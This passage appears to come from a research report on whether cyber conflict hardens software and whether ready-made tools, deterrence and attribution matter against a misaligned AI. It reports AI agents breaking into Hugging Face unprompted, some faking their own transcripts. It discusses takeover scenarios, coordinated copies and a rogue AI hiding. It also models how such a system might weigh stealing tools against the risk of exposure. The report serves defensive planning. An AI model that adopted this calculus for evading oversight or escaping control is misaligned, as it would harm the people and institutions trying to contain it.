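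The available numbers suggest that the US government discloses many of the flaws it reviews. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the first public annual count lists 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Officials had already considered ten of these flaws in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept them secret for a while.

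The count does not show how many flaws the government kept, how serious each disclosed flaw was, or how long an agency had used it before warning the maker. The rules allow exceptions, for example where an agreement with a contractor or foreign partner forbids disclosure. A percentage also counts a minor bug the same as EternalBlue, so an agency that disclosed 91% of its flaws could still have kept the most dangerous 9%.

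Thirty-nine disclosures is a small number compared with the 1,100 fixes Microsoft released in a single month. They may matter more than their number suggests, because an agency's researchers look for flaws that others are unlikely to find. But most of the hardening that conflict produces must come from other sources, chiefly companies and governments that expect to be attacked.

### Trends in attacks

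If decades of conflict had made computers harder to exploit, records of attacks might show it, but the usual measures give mixed results.

| Measure | Earlier values | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days that attackers used | 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 | 90 in 2025 |
| Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time before victims learn of an intrusion | 146 days in 2015, 11 days in 2024 | 14 days in 2025 |
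| Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |

The zero-day counts come from Google, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes them as stable. But the count can rise when defence improves, because breaking into a well-protected phone now sometimes takes three or more flaws where fewer used to be enough, and each one adds to the total. The count can also fall if attackers get better at hiding. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser makers' work has been effective, but add that attackers have also become harder to observe.

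According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), Google first counted 75 zero-days for 2024 and 98 for 2023. It has since raised both totals, so the figure for 2025 may also grow.

The times to first attack also come from Google, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that, on average, attacks began before a patch existed. The average includes only flaws that somebody exploited, so it can fall even when software owners become safer. This would happen if owners patched so quickly that attackers gave up on published flaws and used only zero-days. Better detection of zero-days would also lower the average.

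Garrity's figures are less alarming. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before publication rose in 2025. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share fell in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were newly exploited. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, much as in earlier periods. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of new high-severity flaws that were exploited doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. The two companies use different definitions and have different customers, so neither result refutes the other.

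CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws published by mid-November 2026 were on it. This may mean that most flaws are of little use to attackers, or that attackers have not yet exploited them. The list is also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines in the first half of the year, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

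Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures how long intruders go unnoticed. The median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. Part of the improvement is probably real, since 52% of victims in 2025 found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% a year earlier. But ransomware gangs announce their presence when they demand money, so more ransomware shortens the median without any improvement in defence. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median for espionage cases was 122 days. Mandiant's figures also exclude undetected intrusions. A suspected Chinese group had used a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix appeared in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

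The espionage figure is more relevant to a misaligned system that wants to stay hidden, and it gives little support to the idea that intruders no longer have time to work.

### Ukraine's defence since 2022

Ukraine is the best test of whether attacks lead to stronger defenses, because Russian hackers had targeted it for years before the full-scale invasion. In December 2015 they cut power to about 225,000 customers. In April 2022 they tried to attack the grid again with a new version of malware they had used in 2016. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the Slovak security company ESET, which had studied the earlier version, discovered the malware and stopped the attack.

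The Ukrainian government had also prepared by changing the law shortly before the invasion so that it could move official data to servers abroad, beyond the reach of missiles. Foreign governments and companies such as Microsoft helped it watch its networks.

Serious cyberattacks on Ukraine seem to have become rarer. In the first half of 2024, Ukraine's computer emergency response team recorded 1,739 incidents, 19% more than in the previous six months, but critical incidents fell by 90% and high-severity ones by 71%. Better defence may explain the drop, or Russian hackers may have turned from destruction to quieter spying on the armed forces, which would produce fewer incidents that the team rates as critical. Russia could also destroy power stations with missiles, so it had less reason to spend months hacking them.

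Ukraine's defence sometimes failed. In December 2023 hackers disabled Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and cut off service to about 24 million customers. Ukraine's record shows that a prepared country with a lot of foreign help can limit the damage from a skilled state attacker. It is weaker evidence about countries that have only watched the war, and about attackers that cannot use missiles instead of cyberattacks.

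### Would the repairs have happened anyway?

Even if computers have become harder to exploit, rivalry between states may not be the main reason. Microsoft made security a priority in January 2002, after the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its products. Nobody has shown that a state made either worm. Banks and shops pay for defence because criminals steal from them, and software companies fix bugs because customers dislike crashes. About 40% of the hacking groups that Mandiant observed in its 2025 investigations sought money, and 16% were spying.

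Other security improvements did begin as responses to state hacking. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company stopped trusting computers merely because they were on its internal network, an early version of zero trust. In response to Volt Typhoon, CISA asked utilities to plan for isolating their systems. Ransomware gives a utility reason to keep backups, but much less reason to look for an intruder who has waited silently for five years.

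Project Glasswing is only partly a product of conflict between states. Anthropic trains models to write code because customers pay for it, and the models became skilled at finding flaws as a result. Glasswing's partners include banks and software companies that would want protection from criminals even if no state threatened them. Fear of hostile states strengthened the argument for giving defenders early access, but someone would very likely have used such a model to repair software without that threat. Interstate conflict therefore probably explains only a modest part of ordinary patching, and a larger part of isolation plans and the search for hidden intruders. Those two measures would be especially useful against a patient misaligned system.

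### What stays exposed

Glasswing helps most where a maintainer can write a patch and the owner can install it. Much industrial equipment fails one of these conditions. A pump controller may stay in use for decades, long after its maker has closed or stopped supporting it, and its owner may be unable to stop the pump for an update. For a machine that nobody patches, u in the formula is 1, so the attacker can use every vulnerability it finds.

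Engineers often connect such machines to modern networks through a small converter, which gives attackers a way in. Researchers disclosed a flaw in one widely sold type in April 2026, and attackers were exploiting it by June, according to headlines collected in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026).

Small utilities have the same kind of old equipment and few people to maintain it. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people, and federal law does not require systems that small to assess their cyber risks. The Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the larger systems it had recently inspected had broken basic rules on such assessments and emergency plans. A town with one part-time operator could hardly bring in a security firm like Mandiant to investigate an attack, as Cal Water, a large Californian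 utility, did when Iranian hackers attacked it in 2026. Cal Water said the hackers had not reached its control systems.

Routers, firewalls and similar devices are another gap, because most cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders. Attackers can also deceive people instead of exploiting machines. Email phishing fell to 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but phone calls that tricked staff rose to 11%. A misaligned AI system that persuades well could do the same.

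### The strongest case for hardening, and what would refute it

The best version of the argument compares two worlds in which the same misaligned system appears. In a peaceful world, nobody has had much reason to search for software flaws, so defenders have repaired perhaps 5% of them. A system that can find 95% of flaws then has 902.5 of every 1,000 available to exploit. In a world with a long history of attacks, defenders have repaired 95%, and the same system has 47.5. The second world also has stockpiles of exploits, but a system this capable hardly needs them, and most go out of date. It also has people who know how to investigate an intrusion and rebuild a network, whom a peaceful world would have to train during the emergency.

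The comparison overstates the benefit of conflict in two ways. First, crime and commerce would have prompted some repairs in the peaceful world, so its defenders would have done better than 5%. Second, the figure of 47.5 assumes that owners install patches promptly. If half the patches were missing, the system would have about 499 flaws to exploit in the supposedly hardened world. The argument is still strong for well-run companies that update their software automatically, which include many of the most valuable targets for a misaligned system.

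Repeated searches could disprove the claim that repairs are using up the supply of serious flaws. If the claim is right, a newer model should find far fewer of them in code that Mythos has already searched and maintainers have repaired. If it found as many as before in code that had hardly changed, the claim would be wrong. Researchers could also keep the attacker constant by having the same model, with the same tools, attack copies of several organisations' networks each year. If the model got in just as often after years of patching, the patching would have failed to make those networks harder to break into, even if millions of flaws had been repaired.

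## Deterrence and attribution against an attacker that is not a state

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Much of deterrence depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. Governments developed both for opponents with officials, budgets and territory, and a misaligned AI system may have none of these.

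### How governments answered WannaCry

The response to WannaCry, the worm that spread with the NSA's stolen exploit in May 2017, shows how attribution works between states. In June the Washington Post reported that the NSA had blamed North Korea. British officials did so publicly in October, and the White House followed on 18 December, seven months after the attack, according to The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack*. Tom Bossert, then a White House security adviser, defended the delay, saying a wrong answer would have hurt national security more than a quick one would have helped it. He said US intelligence pointed to an order from North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

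That intelligence remains secret, but the government later published some of its other evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* explains that WannaCry resembled earlier malware by the same hackers, who had spread versions of it through servers they also used in other attacks. Investigators traced linked email and social media accounts, false names, accounts that held stolen passwords, shared pieces of code, and internet addresses, some of them North Korean. The case depends on the hackers having reused these resources, which connected WannaCry to the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

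In September 2018 the US Justice Department announced charges against Park Jin Hyok for conspiracy to commit computer fraud and wire fraud. The Treasury imposed sanctions on him and on the North Korean front company that employed him. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that he was in North Korea, beyond the reach of American police. No court has therefore tested the evidence. North Korea has dismissed accusations that it carries out cyberattacks, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Trump blames North Korea for worldwide ransomware attack in May*.

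There is little sign that the response changed North Korea's behaviour. The United States imposed sanctions over the Sony attack in January 2015 (FDD, *U.S. Presses Criminal Charges and Sanctions against North Korean Cyber Operative*, 2018), before both the bank theft and WannaCry. The group was still breaking into banks in 2018, and two North Korean groups were among the users of ARTEX in 2026. In December 2017, Bossert admitted that there was not "a lot of room left" to put pressure on the country (Fortune, 2017). The response may still have had some effect, since nobody can count the attacks that North Korea considered and gave up.

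Disruption works on any attacker whose servers and accounts defenders can find, including one that doesn't respond to threats. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Microsoft, Facebook and other companies had disabled North Korean operations that were still infecting computers. The United States later adopted a doctrine of "persistent engagement". According to The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, its goals are to disrupt attacks and raise the costs for adversaries.

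### Nye's four mechanisms

The political scientist Joseph Nye described four ways to discourage cyberattacks in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). A defender can threaten punishment, or it can make an attack unlikely to succeed, which Nye calls denial. Entanglement discourages an attacker that would also be harmed by the attack, and norms discourage an attacker whose reputation would suffer.

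A simple formula can hold all four. A calculating attacker gains from an attack if

p(B − K) − q(C + R) − W > 0.

Here p is the chance of success, B is the gain from success, and K is the harm that success does to the attacker itself. q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, C is the punishment, R is the loss of reputation, and W is the resources an attempt uses. Denial lowers p and raises W, entanglement raises K, and attribution affects only punishment and reputation.

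Suppose that p and q are both 0.5, B is 100, K is 20, and C and R add up to 100. The expected gain from the attack is 40 and the expected loss is 50, even before counting the resources the attack uses, so a state would hold back. If the attacker has no reputation and nothing to confiscate, that loss disappears, and the attack is worthwhile unless it uses resources worth more than 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much of ordinary deterrence a misaligned system might escape.

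Deterrence by punishment requires an attacker that can be located and has something to lose. Even in North Korea's case, there was a programmer to charge and a company to sanction. An escaped AI system could run on other people's machines in many countries, and a government that bombed or seized those machines would mostly hurt their owners. The government could threaten to delete the system, but this would deter it only if holding back would keep it safe. If its developers plan to retrain or replace it anyway, it has little reason to hold back. Threatening one copy may also have little effect if other copies would continue to pursue the same goal.

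Nye mentions one punishment that needs no attribution. A victim can publish the attacker's code, which lets software makers repair the flaws it exploits. A misaligned system would lose its stolen exploits this way, just as a state would lose its own.

Denial requires only that the attacker has limited time and resources. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attackers, but he expects a major intelligence agency to get through most defences eventually. A misaligned system could be in either group, depending on its skill. Unlike the other mechanisms, denial can protect a network even if the attacker ignores the risks and tries anyway, though the evidence on hardening showed that this protection is uneven. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a defence able to stop a superintelligence would also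 stop a criminal, a hostile state or an AI company using a superintelligence to seize power. The post argues for trying to build such a defence, though doing so would be difficult.

Entanglement deters only attackers that benefit from the world as it is. In 2009 China's armed forces wanted the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank pointed out how much China would lose, and the government sided with the bank. North Korea trades so little that entanglement hardly restrains it.

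As long as a misaligned AI system needs people to keep its hardware running, it may be more entangled with the economy than any state is, which would discourage it from attacks that disrupt the economy. But this dependence gives it hardly any reason to avoid stealing passwords or copying itself, because these leave the economy intact. The restraint would also weaken as robots took over the work of maintaining the hardware. An AI system that wrongly believed it could manage without people would not be restrained by this dependence at all.

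Norms depend on the attacker having a reputation to protect, and they develop slowly. In the 1950s the US Army treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment, and the taboo on using them grew over decades. Nye thinks a ban on possessing cyberweapons would be almost impossible to verify, and favours a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts endorsed limits of that kind.

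A misaligned system may behave well to keep its developers' trust, but once it has escaped and they know it is misaligned, it has no reputation left to protect. A norm could still restrain a system that had absorbed it in training, but perhaps only selectively, since the agents that rejected social engineering during the Hugging Face breach continued with the break-in.

### RAND's options against a rogue AI

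If deterrence failed, a government would have to stop the system by other means. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examined three options that the United States might use on its own, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The paper considers only the most extreme case, in which an AI system has spread or is likely to spread around the world and endangers humanity.

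One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The strongest effect would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres per warhead, so reaching a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150 explosions. Even then, many computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The power grids that people depend on might fail, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer warns that an AI system with shielded machines or backups could end up better off than its human opponents after the attack.

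Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI system can't spread or coordinate its copies. The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take, but a government would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably outside the United States. A more practical choice is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns the names of websites into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

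Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any shutdown would seriously harm hospitals, banks and utilities. It would also only contain the AI system, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue system with other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power it needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system's copies and delete them. Vermeer finds these tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. Hunter/killer AI could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal computing power. However, a hunter restrained enough for people to control might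 lose to an opponent without restraints. Both kinds of program would have to break into computers and stay there, much as the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to do. A government that built them in advance would be adding to its stockpile, and a misaligned system might steal or subvert them.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. He recommends trying to prevent such a crisis and planning for one with other countries in advance. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which could be enough if people noticed the system early. He also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the system, though he thinks they are likely to be critical.

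### Attribution when the suspects include an AI

Early on, a government might not know that it was facing an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which researchers and current and former US officials played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it.

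In the exercises, the officials' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for fighting around Taiwan. Against terrorists they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and against a rogue AI they wanted rapid Chinese help in locking down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. The exercises are evidence about how officials reason, but not about how AI agents would behave, because the organisers had decided the agents' actions in advance.

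Blaming the wrong attacker could therefore be worse than blaming no one. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until US prosecutors charged a criminal gang in 2015. A misaligned system could deliberately cause such a mistake by using a state's leaked tools or hijacked access. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of vital systems, isolate suspect data centres and prepare to disable dangerous robots.

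Companies that sell computing power could provide evidence that investigators did not have in 2017. Every AI system runs on processors, and the companies that rent them out know which account paid. A company that runs a model for customers may also have the instructions they gave it and the model's written reasoning. Such records can show whether a person ordered an attack, which is hard to learn from malware alone. OpenAI used them to identify its own agents nine days after the Hugging Face breach began, and Amazon used them to learn what ARTEX agents were doing.

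The records have gaps, because a stolen API key leads to its owner rather than the attacker, and a system on hijacked machines may leave no customer records at all. Some of the agents at OpenAI had also made tools for faking entries in their own transcripts. The evidence against North Korea depended on years of reused accounts and code, but an AI system could create new accounts and code for every attack. In the exercises, players noted that the US government would need network owners to share what they knew about the agents. Agreeing on this in advance would save time in a crisis, and would be just as useful if the attacker turned out to be a state.

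### Holding the operators responsible

Deterrence can also target the people who build and run AI systems. A company has an address, money and a reputation, even if its model does not. If courts made companies pay for the harm their agents caused, companies would have a reason to test and monitor those agents more closely. States could also hold each other responsible. Nye discusses norms that oblige a government to help investigate attacks launched from its territory. Such norms would apply even if nobody there had ordered the attack.

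Liability works less well for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has far too little reason to spend on prevention. Insurance requirements or rules that apply before an accident could narrow this gap, but experts are not confident that such measures will come. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 specialists in early 2025 about 11 types of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism about most of them.

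State secrecy also makes attribution harder. If an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE deleted itself, a victim would struggle to prove that it came from the US Army. Threatening an operator that has lost control of its system is also of little use, because the operator can no longer recall it.

### Bargaining with an AI system

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose dealing with AI systems directly, by letting them own property, make contracts and go to court. They compare the relationship between people and a misaligned system to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better at peace but each has a reason to strike first. People might want to switch the system off, and the system might attack to prevent it. With these rights, both sides could profit from a long series of small trades. The system would then have assets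 and a future to lose, as ordinary deterrence requires.

Whether this would keep the peace depends on how much an attack could win. Let v be the value to the system of each round of trade, a its one-time gain from attacking, and z what it gets in each later round after an attack. If d is the chance that the relationship lasts for another round, the system does better by trading when

d ≥ (a − v) / (a − z).

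If a system gains 3 from each round of trade, 5 from an attack, and 1 from each round after an attack, trade is at least as good as attacking only when the chance of another round is 50% or more. If the attack would gain it 30, that chance has to be at least 93%. A system that expected a 90% chance of another round would therefore trade when an attack gains 5 and attack when it gains 30. If it could take over completely and then gain more in each later round than trade would give it, no chance of another round would be high enough to make it trade. Bargaining is therefore most plausible with systems that are useful and somewhat dangerous, and least plausible with one that expects to win.

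The system would also have to believe the offer. Developers replace their models often, and keeping a promise not to delete one may conflict with everyone else's safety. People would have no reliable way to check the system's promises either. A bargain also requires a system that cares about continuing to exist. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, suggests that an early misaligned system might care because it may not know how to build a successor that shares its goals. The post predicts that such a system would flee, which could happen before anyone had offered it terms. Players in the RAND exercises had a more basic problem, because the agents in the scenario did not communicate and nobody knew what they wanted.

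The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been poor partners for a deal, because they were trying to pass a test and might not have cared about an offer of property or a longer life.

### Which defences carry over

| Defence | Does it require attribution? | Use against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Charges, sanctions and military retaliation | Yes | Mainly against the people or state behind it |
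| Public blame | Yes | Mainly against its developer or operator |
| Economic dependence | No | Discourages some attacks while it needs people |
| Closing accounts and servers | Only enough to find them | Takes away its resources |
| Publishing its attack code | No | Makes its exploits less useful |
| Patches, isolation and backups | No | Help as far as they can withstand its skill |

The difference should affect what governments do with the software flaws they find. An agency may keep a flaw secret partly so that it can use it to retaliate against a rival state. The threat of retaliation may deter the rival, but it would do almost nothing to deter an attacker with no networks of its own to lose, and that attacker could find and use the same flaw while it remains unrepaired.

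## What ready-made tools would add at different levels of AI capability

The threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker with no networks of its own, so the capabilities such an attacker could obtain and use matter more. The table compares the seven kinds of capability. An "outside" system is one that does not work for the capability's owner.

| Capability | Does it last? | Can a misaligned system reach it? | Can it use it? | Does it save work? |
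|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | For years while secret; afterwards only on unpatched machines | Easily after a leak; otherwise with difficulty | Yes, with modest skill | Much for a system that cannot find flaws, little for one that can |
| Hidden access | Until passwords change or someone notices | Hard from outside; immediate for the operator's own agent | Yes in office networks; machinery takes longer | Months of watching a network |
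| Models with fewer safeguards | As long as someone keeps a copy | Hard to steal; no theft needed if the model itself is misaligned | Depends on its permissions | Little for an equally skilled outsider |
| Attack agents and harnesses | For years, if newer models can drive them | A public harness by download; an army's agent by theft or capture | A public harness, yes; no army agent is known to work yet | Hours for a harness; perhaps more for code that hides and spreads |
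| Influence systems | Accounts until a platform removes them; profiles go out of date | By breaking into the operator's controls | Yes, while the operator's devices keep running | Months of building accounts, but little persuasive skill |
| Biodefence assets | Pathogens for decades | Data through a network; pathogens only through people | Only with a laboratory and staff | A great deal, because software cannot make material |
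| Armed systems | For years | Hard from outside; easier for a model in the command software | For a short time without crews | A great deal, until robots run the factories |

For a highly capable outside system, no row is favourable in every column. Tools such as a leaked exploit or a public harness would be easy to get but would save it little work. A pathogen or a fleet of drones would be among the tools that save it the most, but people would have to hand them over, load them or launch them. Hidden access comes closest to being both useful and usable, but it is hard to steal and can easily be lost.

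The answers change if the misaligned system already works for the organisation that owns the tools. An agency's model, a hacking group's agent or a laboratory's ordering software would not have to steal anything, and would not look unusual handling dangerous things. This is true in nearly every row, although these organisations have little in common.

Most digital capabilities lose value faster than physical ones. Trained models and harnesses are exceptions. A thief can copy them as easily as a password, but they stay useful for much longer.

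Some columns have better evidence than others. Patch dates and investigations of break-ins show roughly how long exploits and hidden access last. The evidence on use is narrower. AI agents have broken into ordinary companies without being told to, but nobody has reported one using a state's stolen exploit, an influence network or an armed fleet for its own purposes.

### A dilemma about skill

The main objection to worrying about stockpiled offensive tools is that a weak AI system could not use them even if it found them, and a very capable one would not need them. If both claims are true, stockpiles add nothing to the danger at any level of capability.

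The best-known source for the claim about capable systems is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human abilities. Bostrom describes "superpowers" such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In Bostrom's scenario the system improves itself, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly once people can no longer stop it.

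A blog's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020) quote Bostrom as saying that we can foresee the outcome without knowing the detailed means, provided the system has no intellectual peers and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the argument, uses the premise that the system could take control of any resources on Earth, including people. Those resources would include every arsenal, so on this view the system might well take the stockpiles, but it would not need them to win.

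Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a beginner playing a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. The comparison is a good reason not to demand an exact account of how a superintelligence would win. But in chess both sides start with the same pieces, while an AI system might start with no hardware, money or weapons of its own. How much this disadvantage matters depends on how far the system's skill exceeds everyone else's.

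In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities, rather than superpowers, worked together against people. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, which is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

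These copies would need a place to run where people could not switch them off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit people to rent servers for them, or keep using a company's computers while faking signs of ordinary work. From there they could make money, develop weapons or look for ways to take over existing ones. Karnofsky thinks such a takeover might be possible if the copies greatly outnumbered the people working on computer security. If armies had already given AI systems drones to operate, the systems might not need to break in.

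The essay therefore describes systems that could use existing weapons and would have some reason to want them. Its most demanding assumption is that AI systems all over the world would coordinate against people. Karnofsky sets aside the question of whether they would want to, and the estimate of how many there would be doesn't answer it.

The dilemma's claim about weak systems is too strong. WannaCry had no intelligence, yet it spread worldwide using an NSA exploit, and cheap language models can operate a public harness. A weak system probably cannot choose valuable targets, recover from surprises or keep going while people search for it. A stockpile of ready-made tools could let it do serious damage, but that is some way short of a catastrophe that people cannot stop.

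### A model of the time saved

The dilemma leaves out systems of middling skill. A simple model shows where they fit. Let B be the time a system needs to build a capability and A the time it needs to acquire an existing one and get it working. The time saved is

S = B − A,

or zero if acquiring takes longer than building. A system that can do neither saves nothing. These three examples are invented:

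| System | Time to build | Time to acquire | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cannot build | Cannot acquire | None |
| Middling | 200 days | 20 days | 180 days |
| Very capable | 1 day | 2 days | None |

The weak and very capable systems fit the dilemma, while the middling system gains about six months. That could matter a great deal if its developers were likely to discover its aims within the year, but it would matter much less if nobody was trying to find out.

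The model also allows for a system that can acquire a capability but could never build it, such as one that can follow Coruna's documentation but cannot find a flaw in an iPhone. For that system, the stockpile makes a new kind of attack possible rather than just saving time.

Many copies working together would shorten the building time, but only for work that they can divide. Suppose that 60 of the middling system's 200 days are waiting time, which no amount of labour can shorten. With n copies sharing the rest, building takes

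B(n) = 60 + 140/n

days. Ten copies would need 74 days and a thousand would need just over 60. If acquiring the capability still takes 20 days, even Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies would save about 40 days by stealing it. For writing software the waiting time may be close to zero. For watching how a power company's staff work, or letting a fake account grow old, it may be most of the total.

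### How long the middle stage might last

An AI system leaves the middle stage when it can build a capability as quickly as it can steal one. In the example, building takes ten times as long as stealing. If the building time halved every four months and the stealing time stayed the same, the two would be equal after about 13 months, since a tenfold reduction takes about 3.3 halvings. If the building time halved every eight months, the stage would last about 27 months.

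But better hacking also makes stealing faster. If the time needed to build tools halved every four months and the time needed to steal them halved every eight, the stage would again last about 27 months. If both halved every four months, building would always take ten times as long as stealing. But after a year, stealing would save only about 23 days instead of 180, which would hardly be worth any extra risk.

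These rates are assumptions, because no one has published measurements of how long models take to build the kinds of capability in the table. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the stage could be short for ordinary exploits. Models have solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, although each task starts from a known flaw. In November, Google's analysts expected sophisticated attacks with no human involvement within three to six months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

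Google and Anthropic both sell AI and security products, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a test. The test is also limited because its targets do not change their defences during an attack. The evidence suggests that the best models may pass through the middle stage for common software within a year or two, and may already have done so for neglected systems.

A stockpile of ready-made tools that is useless to the newest AI system could still help thousands of older ones. Cheaper and openly available models trail the leading ones, by less than a year on one estimate, and people will keep using small models because they cost less to run. Each of these systems would be easier to defeat than the newest one, but there would be more of them, and fewer people would be watching each one.

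### Assets that intelligence alone does not produce

The strongest reply to the dilemma is that a very capable system might still lack things it cannot get by thinking. Physical material is the plainest example, since a system may know exactly how to make an explosive or a vaccine and still have to wait for the ingredients to arrive. Existing footholds are another, because they take months of observation to build.

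Authority works differently because it depends on recognition by other people or machines. Software makers, for instance, sign their updates with a secret number called a signing key, and customers' computers install updates with the right signature. As far as anyone knows, even an extremely capable system could not calculate a well-chosen signing key. It would have to steal the key, persuade someone to use it or find a flaw in how computers check signatures. Intelligence helps with all of these, but each requires a particular key, person or flaw to exist.

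Trust also takes time to build. A laboratory fills orders from a customer it knows, and officers follow instructions from a headquarters that has been right before. A misaligned system could earn this trust by working well for months, as an honest one would. If it had to act sooner, it would need to rely on trust that someone else had already earned.

War produces practical knowledge that is hard to write down. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes fighters learning on the battlefield how to use a weapon and get past countermeasures. It cites reports that members of Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but this was before those reports, so the rise does not show that the training worked. So far, this kind of skill has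 spread from person to person. An AI model might learn some of it from recordings of thousands of drone flights, which would make the recordings worth stealing.

The reply defends the claim that ready-made assets matter, but it gives less support to the claim that conflict is to blame for them. Many of the things that a capable system could not produce by thinking alone would exist even in a peaceful world, because companies create signing keys, cloud laboratories and trusted customer accounts for ordinary business. Conflict is more clearly responsible for pathogen collections, hidden access to power companies and armed drones.

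Automated factories would make physical material easier to replace, but trust and legal authority might stay scarce for longer because they depend on people who can withdraw them.

### Stolen tools that reveal the thief

Even a useful tool may be risky to steal. Its makers know how it works and can write rules to detect it, and they may have hidden a switch in it that disables it. They may also be monitoring where they store it. Security staff already plant false passwords that raise an alarm when anyone tries them, and Amazon's imitation AI services recorded what ARTEX agents were doing.

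Both problems fit into the model. Let w be the chance that the stolen capability works. If it fails, the system has spent A days on the theft and still has to build its own. Let b be the chance that the theft exposes the system, and D the delay that exposure would cause. The expected saving is then

S = wB − A − bD.

If there is no risk of exposure, the middling system gains from theft whenever the tool has more than a 10% chance of working (20 divided by 200). If the chance is 50%, theft saves 80 days on average. But if there is also a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would set the system back 1,000 days (D), theft loses it 20 days on average. If exposure meant permanent deletion, D would be far larger, and a cautious system would leave almost any guarded tool alone.

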